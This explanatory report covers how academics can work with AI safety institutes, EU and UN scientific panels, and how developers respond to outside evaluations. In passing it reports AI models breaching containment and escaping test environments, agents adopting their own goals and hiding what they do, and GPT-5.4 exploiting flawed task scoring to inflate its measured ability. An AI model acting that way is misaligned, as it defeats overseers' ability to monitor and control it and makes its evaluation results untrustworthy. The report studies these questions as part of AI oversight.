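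The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. NIST (2024) published the first member list the following February. It includes 36 universities and colleges, from Princeton and Stanford to Scripps College. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also joined, as did METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, so developers and their evaluators were advising on the same guidelines. Membership eventually passed 280 organizations.

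Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement and contributes expertise, data, products or models. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but not money, so a university has to pay for its own people's time.

The agreement restricts who can take part more than most academic collaborations do. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the university must name everyone who contributes, even people who only help informally and never deal with NIST. A new doctoral student can't take part until NIST signs an amendment adding the student's name.

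Since 2026 the agreement has also limited what members can say about the consortium in public. They may use one paragraph written by NIST and repost NIST's announcements. A member that wants to publish an outside piece "such as an Op-Ed" must send NIST the draft for clearance. The clearance rule seems aimed at publicity rather than research papers, but it could apply to an academic who wants to criticize a standard the consortium is drafting. A university should ask NIST to confirm in writing that the university's papers don't need clearance.

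It is hard to tell what the consortium achieved in its first two years. NIST credits it with laying a foundation for global AI metrology (the science of measurement), but the 2026 announcement doesn't name a standard or test that the members finished.

The consortium's purpose has changed since then. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it new aims, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop described this as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. Existing members didn't have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

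In its official notice, NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing". Two months later, it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, so the work had probably slowed or stopped.

NIST planned six task groups. One will identify gaps in the science of AI evaluation, which is probably the best fit for academics who design tests. Others will draft testing standards, write templates for documenting models and develop tools for assessing risks. A group on chemical and biological security is restarting. The sixth will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses that matter when analysts use language models, such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. Universities, including those outside the US, can apply at any time, and NIST accepts suitable applicants in the order they apply.

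### Britain's grant programs

Academics who need money would do better with the UK AI Security Institute, which has run three grant programs. The first, Systemic Safety Grants, began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute received over 300 applications. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each project could receive up to £200,000, and 17 of the 20 included a university.

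Some of the winners were developing evaluations. An Oxford team proposed tests for agents that operate computers, and Yali Du of King's College London proposed to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology planned to measure the privacy risk from models that can work out where someone took a photo. Many of the other projects were about how organizations use AI, for example in courts and local government. The institute expected useful findings within a year, but its announcement covers only plans, so anyone judging the program will have to look for each team's papers.

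The second program, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 to universities and nonprofits worldwide. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page sets out the terms. Grants run from £50,000 to £200,000. A "research sponsor" from the institute helps each shortlisted team finish its proposal, and winners attend regular progress meetings. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. The sponsor can stop a team from repeating work the institute has already done, but can also influence the research question before the team has any money. Paying in arrears gives the institute leverage throughout the project, and is harder on universities that can't cover a postdoc's salary until the payment arrives.

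The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is the largest of the three, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the AI Security Institute announced 60 winners in February 2026. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding available at £27 million, of which £5.6 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund.

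This matters less than it would for an audit, because most of the research doesn't judge a company's product. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to controlling AI. Ben Van Roy's project, described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, is a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. But a grant recipient who later tests an OpenAI model should find out and disclose whose money paid for the grant, because a grant awarded in a government's name may be funded by others.

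The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for projects in the wider program. A university can easily spend four months hiring a postdoc. Future rounds are uncertain too. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. Its *The Alignment Project* page now calls a similar program in 2026 unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A group that kept its staff on for the summer round would have been left without funding.

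The grant agreement in any of these programs determines what the recipient may publish. A university should read it as carefully as it would a developer's contract and look for any clause that lets the institute or another funder approve papers.

### Writing tests under contract

A grant applicant usually proposes the research question, but a contractor works on one the institute has chosen. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute's 2025 name change, explains how it builds tests, which shows where academics could help. Experts write open-ended questions, each with a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain. A language model grades the answers against the rubric, and the institute calibrates the grader using scores from human experts. The institute also separates the questions used to get the best performance out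 of a model from those used to measure that performance, because reusing them would inflate the score.

Suppose the institute hires the invented biology team to write 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures. Two biologists mark 300 answers from a downloadable model, and the automatic grader agrees with them on 285, or 95%. If only 20 of the 300 answers would help someone do harm, and the grader marked 15 of those as harmless, it has still missed three-quarters of the harmful answers. The biologists would need to rewrite the rubric before anyone relied on the grader.

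A university has to finish its tests before the unreleased model arrives, because it could hardly write and check a new one in the time available afterwards. The institute planned to run automated tests within a few days and report within one to two weeks. Worrying results would lead to another week or two of testing with more human effort, and then to several weeks of intensive work by experts. The university's biologists might be useful again in that last stage.

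The institute may want to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and its agreement with a developer may prevent it from showing academics the results. The biology team could ask to keep 50 of the questions and to publish its method with results from downloadable models. That would give a doctoral student material for a thesis even if the rest stayed secret.

### Lending staff

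An academic who joins an institute temporarily will probably see more than a contractor. In December 2025 NIST said CAISI would bring in experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits (ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from Oxford.

The academic would have to work on the institute's priorities and get permission to publish. That is reasonable for a professor on leave but risky for a postdoc who needs papers to find the next job. The university should agree beforehand which existing projects the academic can continue, who owns any code they write, and what they can work on afterwards. The last matters because a developer might object if someone who had seen its secrets later led an outside test of the same model.

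### Who ran the joint tests

A partner can write part of a government test without running it. The international network of institutes has published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues used the official reports to categorize what each institute did.

| Exercise | Who designed the tests | Who ran models | Kenya's recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, UK, US | None |
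| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia and France added parts | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Labeled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore and the UK led; Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea added parts | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, as well as translating, labeling and analyzing |

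Every institute that led an exercise also ran models. Kenya took on much more of the design between February and July 2025, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring guides. The other three institutes that added parts to the July exercise all ran models.

Kenya's lower income doesn't fully explain why there is no record of it running models, because there is no record of Canada doing so either. The official reports may also be incomplete, and either country may have preferred its role. Developers' secrecy is an unlikely explanation, at least for the multilingual tests, because Singapore used two models that anyone can download.

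The institutes that controlled the tests didn't always score them reliably. In February 2025 the automatic scorer disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In July the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, but don't claim that this caused the errors. Japan's experience suggests that more control wouldn't have been enough. Japan co-led the multilingual tests and ran some of its own, yet Japanese had the highest disagreement in that exercise, at 18.9%.

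Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and should get direct access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. A university joining a government test could ask for the same terms. The right to keep using the data and tools is probably the most valuable, because the university could then repeat the test on later models without the institute.

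### What governments add, and whom they depend on

A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice is correct but usually doesn't know what a particular terrorist group has already tried. The UK institute argues that state evaluators can use such national security information. In the United States, a testing taskforce called TRAINS brings together experts from the National Security Agency, the Defense and Energy departments and other parts of government, a group no university could assemble. NIST reports that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026.

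Governments also find it easier to get unreleased models. CAISI has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The UK institute advertises priority access to leading models. But developers grant this access voluntarily. If a company stopped cooperating with an institute, the institute's academic partners would lose access to that company's models too. The UK institute also has a closer tie to developers than many academics do, since it tests models from companies that help pay for its grants. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act gives it a legal right to examine models.

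### When the government changes its mind

So far, political pressure is easier to see in the choice of topics than in the results. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and on the influence of adversaries' AI. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias. The institute had previously been interested in whether AI gives people safe advice, so the researchers in the invented housing study might have found a partner there. They would now have trouble interesting either institute, while the biology team would have less trouble than before.

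The NIST consortium's new aim of promoting American AI creates another difficulty, because a member might find that a Chinese model gives safer medical advice than its American rivals. The published rules don't stop the member from reporting this, but NIST would find the result awkward to publicize. Academics who depend on federal grants may also worry about losing them, since the National Science Foundation canceled some grants in 2025.

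Security rules can exclude people as well as topics. If the consortium takes on national security research, NIST alone will decide which members can join the groups doing it, and those members will have to meet extra security requirements (PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*). A university with many foreign students might have to keep some of them off the project. If the work came with limits on publication, the university could also lose the export-control exclusion for fundamental research.

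The biology team could reduce these risks by taking a government contract for the questions that involve sensitive information and using a foundation's money to write a separate public test of ordinary laboratory skills. The doctoral students would work only on the public test. If a new minister lost interest in biology, the team would lose the contract and its access to unreleased models, but the students could finish their theses and the university could run the public test again the following year.

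## Serving on official scientific panels

Academics can also influence governments without running any tests, by serving on scientific advisory panels. Other researchers can't check a panel's opinion by repeating the work, as they could with a test, because the members are judging evidence that other people gathered, some of it confidential. Readers have to rely more on the members' expertise and impartiality, so a member's ties to a developer matter more. Panel members may also have more power than testers. For example, the EU's Scientific Panel, which helps enforce the AI Act, can formally warn the regulator about a model, and the regulator then has to decide whether to act.

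### Who sits on the EU panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so a professor doesn't represent their university and can't send a colleague instead.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each country if there are suitable candidates. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required a PhD or equivalent experience, a research record, and expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing models or measuring the computing power used to train them.

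The European Commission says most members work in academia but doesn't give an exact figure. Ten of the 60 belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at a University of Cambridge research center. Other members come from public bodies and nonprofits. Mantas Mazeika, for example, is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS (2026)).

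Panel members can't work for any company that provides AI systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including holdings above €10,000 in one company, support for their institution in the past five years, and the interests of close relatives. A professor who owns €12,000 of Microsoft shares, works at an institute with a Google grant, and is married to an engineer at Mistral would have to declare all three facts, though none of them is automatically disqualifying. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or keep them out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. It publishes every member's declaration.

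### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Meeting those conditions brings extra duties for the developer. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

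Suppose the invented biology team publishes its finding that a model gave usable forbidden instructions in 12 of 40 attempts. A panel member worried by this can start drafting an alert without the Commission's permission. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat to organize one, and the biology team could present its evidence there. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions and a list of its participants.

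The alert must identify a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Article 90 of the Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, also lets the panel add anything it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

At least 31 of the 60 members must then support the alert. The threshold is a majority of all members, so an abstention normally has the same effect as a vote against. However, the panel's rules of procedure can allow a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

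The panel sends the alert through a secure interface to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Office has two weeks to process the alert, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete. It must decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and asking the developer to reduce the risk. If it decides to act, it first informs a board of member states' representatives, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

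The panel can therefore force a decision but not an investigation. The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, and the list of documents the secretariat must publish doesn't mention alerts, so the biology team might never learn that its paper had prompted one.

### Requesting information from a developer

The panel can't itself demand documents from a developer. For each task, the Commission can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. The rapporteur can ask for a developer's documents if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The request must show that the rapporteur can't do the task without the documents and isn't asking for more than the task requires.

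The AI Office has two weeks to consider a complete request and must take trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the developer, but only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read it, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members have to rely on those three members' account, even when they vote.

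This procedure may not help a member who drafts an alert on their own initiative, because that member may not have been appointed as rapporteur. The first alerts will probably have to rest mainly on public evidence, including academic tests that report their methods in full.

If the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether the evaluation would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else.

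### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's qualified alerts for a year from August 2025, until its full investigative powers began. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until ten months into that period.

On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether new models can still be monitored, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment,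 whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The panel met in person for the first time on November 23 and began planning its work on evaluation methods and several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to then don't mention any qualified alert. The panel may have issued one privately, but it had little need to, since the Commission already knew about the incidents and had the power to demand information.

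The panel's advice can't resolve every obstacle to enforcement. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, which is a legal question that scientific evidence won't settle.

### Two bodies that can only review evidence

The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel has no power to demand documents. UN staff support the panel but don't direct its research, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted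 governments to have more say in choosing the AI panel's experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

This independence has helped the UN panel work quickly. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, while the UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, with findings in seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). On September 21 it released a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. As summarized in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this attack doesn't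 mean more capable agents could be stopped.

The panel had no right to see OpenAI's records, so it had to rely on what the company and others were willing to disclose. Thematic briefs like this one also receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, so that the panel can publish them while governments are still deciding what to do.

Governments agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text. The British government's AI institute provides the secretariat.

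| | EU Scientific Panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses people | The Commission | The General Assembly | Governments nominate advisers, and the chair leads a team of writers |
| Who provides money or support | The Commission pays for tasks it requests, and for travel | UN staff support the panel | The British government provides the secretariat |
| Who controls the text | Members, but the Commission can withhold confidential material | Members | The chair and writers |
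| Access to developers' documents | If the AI Office agrees | Only what developers volunteer | Only what developers volunteer |

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU one. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had different leaders.

### Ties to developers, funders and evaluators

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, which the EU's rules would not allow. Funding is also a concern. The UN's September announcement names the offices that support the panel but not its funders. A few days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's donor is less direct than a job at the company, but members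 should still disclose it.

Critics disagree about how strict the rules on panel members' industry ties should be. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. It warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel wasn't impartial, and cited a recent case about a drug in which this had happened. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued that many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have no such ties.

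The second view is more practical, because a ban on every past tie would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. But managing conflicts by keeping members out of votes can make an alert harder to approve. If ten members had to sit out a vote and still counted toward the total, the alert would need support from 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%.

Ties to evaluators are harder to classify. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the EU panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to work inside OpenAI. The regulation bars members from having certain contracts with a developer but doesn't expressly mention members whose employers have such contracts. Such a member knows a lot about how these models misbehave, but works for an organization that needs OpenAI's cooperation. The secretariat could keep the member off work on OpenAI. The Commission hasn't named the members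 who contributed questions for the company, so outsiders can't tell whether the secretariat did this.

### Time and secrecy

The Commission expects members to attend meetings regularly, comment on documents and help with preparation. It pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office requested. A member who drafts an alert on their own initiative would apparently not be paid for it, which gives the Office some influence over what busy academics choose to work on.

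Members can't reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, but they can still write about public matters. Ten days after the special meeting, panel member Maarten Herbosch published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), which argues that developers might not have to report future incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But a researcher who has read a developer's private answers may struggle to show that a later paper on the same subject doesn't draw on them. If the AI Office closed an alert based on those answers, the members who wrote the alert couldn't publish the evidence to defend themselves.

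### Before accepting a seat

Before accepting a seat, an academic should list every agreement with an AI company, including free credits, consulting and confidential testing, and ask the panel's secretariat in writing which ones would have to end. Giving up a testing agreement for two years could do a laboratory more harm than the seat justifies. The academic's doctoral students may depend on the same agreement, so the academic should tell them about the choice before making it.

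A prospective member should next read the panel's rules of procedure to find out whether members can publish a dissent and how the panel handles votes when someone has a conflict of interest. Anyone already studying a topic the panel is likely to cover should save dated copies of their data and drafts before the first confidential meeting. The university should agree to reduce the academic's teaching, because the Commission won't pay for most of the time spent on panel work. A candidate for the UN panel should also ask who funds its work.

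A researcher who relies on developers for early access to models should probably turn down a seat on the EU panel. They could instead offer to give evidence at one of its hearings, which wouldn't require giving up that access.

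## Getting findings acted on

A panel that hears evidence about a dangerous model may do nothing, and so may a developer that reads a critical paper. Until recently, nobody had counted how often developers of frontier models respond publicly to outsiders' findings.

### The Belfer study

On November 18, 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

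The team first narrowed these to 211 adverse findings from empirical tests of an identifiable model or developer, where the problem might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. It then applied criteria for significant risk that it had set in advance, which left 179.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly credit the finding. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no response. The team documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

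### What the 86% leaves open

A developer could fix a problem without meeting this standard. For example, it might retrain the model and say nothing, or announce better safeguards without mentioning who found the weakness. Brundage and colleagues report that developers dealt with some problems that government institutes found before release, and such fixes could easily go uncredited. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share of significant findings with a fix would be 57% instead of 14%. The Belfer Center team allows for this, concluding only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

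Some findings may not have deserved a fix, because tests can go wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's work on GPT-5.4. The model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that it had exploited flaws in some of the tasks or their scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. METR caught the problem, but a smaller team might have missed it, and a developer would then be right to question the result.

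The public record is also incomplete. Developers have sought control over what evaluators publish, as Stan reported, so the team may have missed unpublished findings. Findings from the summer of 2026 also had less time to get a response than those from 2023.

The 86% combines all three kinds of evaluator, so it doesn't show the rate for universities alone. If academics produced 100 of the 179 findings and got five responses, while the others produced 79 and got 20, the response rate would be 5% for academics and 25% for the others. If academics instead got 20 responses and the others got five, academics would have the higher rate, but the total would be the same.

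There are reasons to expect developers to act on academics' findings less often. An institute that tests a model before release reports directly to the developer, while a professor may publish a paper about a version that the developer has already replaced. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers don't report flaws, or tell only one of the affected developers. The selection rules probably also exclude a lot of academic work. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on extreme risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a study of biased housing advice might not have been included in the 211.

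The researchers have a stake in the result. Casper has co-written proposals for stronger auditing and signed the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, and a low response rate supports the study's case for formal duties to respond. But the result is also unflattering to evaluators, since it suggests much of their work has had little visible effect. Another team could check it by recoding the same 179 findings and counting uncredited fixes separately.

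### Gender Shades

The surest way for an outsider to find out whether a company has fixed a problem is to test the product again. The best-known example is the face recognition audit Gender Shades. Bommasani and colleagues imitated its follow-up when they tried to measure the effect of their transparency index. Joy Buolamwini started the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, and published the results with Timnit Gebru in 2018. They tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The software guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. The test photographs showed members of parliament and were better balanced by sex and skin tone than most collections at the time.

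The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017, with company names removed, and published it with the names about seven weeks later. All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

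| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

In 2018 every product still did worst on darker-skinned women. General progress in face recognition probably doesn't explain the named companies' improvement, since it should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured those two in 2017, and Buolamwini was assessing the effect of her own work.

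The companies may also have improved their results on the test more than they improved the technology. They didn't have the photographs, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later studied 189 algorithms, many of which performed a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

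Gender Shades also shows that a count of public responses can mislead. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so they would probably have met the Belfer Center standard. Face++ seemed the least responsive of the three in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini searched, yet its gap shrank by 30 points. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the retest found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

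We shouldn't expect the same success with every flaw in a frontier model. The companies had a commercial reason to correct the errors in their face software, because doing so made it more accurate for everyone. But a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse more requests may annoy paying customers.

### Telling a silent fix from no fix

To tell whether a developer ignored a finding or addressed it without saying so, researchers need to know when the developer learned of it, what the developer says it did, and how a later version performs.

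| | Flaw gone on retest | Flaw still there on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer announces a fix | The fix probably worked | The fix failed or was too narrow |
| Developer says nothing | A silent fix, or a side effect of another change | No effective fix |

It is hardest to tell whether a report led to a fix when the flaw disappears without explanation. The developer's change log might show the reason, and an embedded evaluator or regulator could ask to see it. Outsiders could run an experiment instead. Suppose a university has found 100 minor flaws in a model. It reports 50 of them, chosen at random, and withholds the other 50 for 90 days. If 30 of the reported flaws and 12 of the unreported ones have gone by then, reporting probably accounts for about 18 of the fixes. The true effect could be larger, because a developer that hears about one flaw may also fix similar ones that weren't reported.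 The experiment is suitable only for minor flaws, because withholding a serious one would be unethical.

Reuel and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to collect and compare outside evaluations. If it also recorded the date of each report, the developer's reply and the result of any retest, researchers studying whether developers act on findings wouldn't have to depend on what companies choose to announce.

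### From finding to retest

Suppose the housing team has reported that a model wrote discriminatory rental advertisements in 43 of 50 attempts in Vietnamese, and it wants the developer to fix this. The team could take the following steps.

1. State exactly what the test supports. OpenAI distinguishes between claims that a model can do something, that a safeguard withstands an attack, and that one model outperforms another under the same conditions. The housing team is making the second kind of claim, about one dated version that it reached through the API. It shouldn't say that the consumer app has the same flaw unless it has tested the app.

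2. Report the conditions of the test. These include the tools and safeguards in place, the number of attempts, and the budget. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a score without a budget would have meant little. The team should also describe its checks for leaked questions and faulty scoring, and list what it couldn't see. Staufer and colleagues would add who the auditors were and who reviewed their work.

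3. Send the flaw report to the developer and ask for a written reply within 30 days. The team should ask whether the developer accepts the finding, what it will change, which version will contain the change, and whether the team can publish the reply. A reasoned refusal is useful too, because readers can judge the reasons. If no reply comes, the paper can give the dates and say so.

4. Retest the new version with the 50 original requests and 50 new ones. If the model now writes 2 of the original advertisements but 24 of the new ones, the developer has fixed little beyond the wording in the report. The team should also ask for some lawful advertisements, in case the model has started refusing those as well.

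5. Send the result to a body that can act on it, whether or not the developer has replied. For a discriminatory advertisement, this could be a housing regulator or a state attorney general. A warning about extreme risks might suit the EU's scientific panel, which can issue a qualified alert.

Whether findings are acted on depends on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's playbook explains what evaluators should report but doesn't commit the company to replying. None of the five conditions that evaluators set out in the AI Evaluator Forum letter requires a company to answer a finding or fix anything.

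The fourth step is more reliable if the questions stay secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot in which, according to the company's researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The team would still have to reveal a few examples so the developer could understand the flaw.

A recent case shows how the fifth step can work. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children to test ChatGPT's safeguards. It judged 41% of the responses harmful, rising to 82% when its testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group says its earlier research, Fake Friend, is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that Virginia is using its work against Elon Musk's companies.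 No court has yet ruled on the evidence. But a state that sues a company can demand its internal documents, which a university can't. If academics' tests end up in court, the company's lawyers will probably go through their logs.

### Required responses in other industries

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that AI policy had neglected what other fields had learned about outside audits. The Belfer Center team compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that similar formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American law has several ways to compel a response.

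In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal. The department's aviation regulator can then require a change.

If the Food and Drug Administration learns of a new risk that it thinks belongs on a drug's label, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should stay the same. The agency can order the change if it finds the explanation unconvincing.

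The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board uses the threat of publicity to get audit firms to fix problems. When its inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction by then.

The aviation rule would probably suit academic findings best, because it requires only a reasoned answer and leaves researchers free to publish. But the safety board is a single expert body, whereas a developer might receive thousands of reports, many of them wrong, and someone would have to check each one before the 90 days began. The accounting rule gives a company a strong reason to act, but waiting a year to publish would be hard on a doctoral student, so the rule would work better for audits of a developer's internal practices. The drug rule needs a regulator that can order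 a change, and no American agency appears to have that general power over AI models.

A regulator also needs a standard to enforce. CDT (2025), an American digital rights group, points out that assessing a system against defined standards can trigger compulsory fixes or decide whether a product may be sold. Housing law already sets a standard for the rental advertisements, but there is no equivalent for how often an agent may deceive its users. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* notes that when evaluators audit companies' social and environmental records against many different standards, people may be unable to compare the results or act on them.

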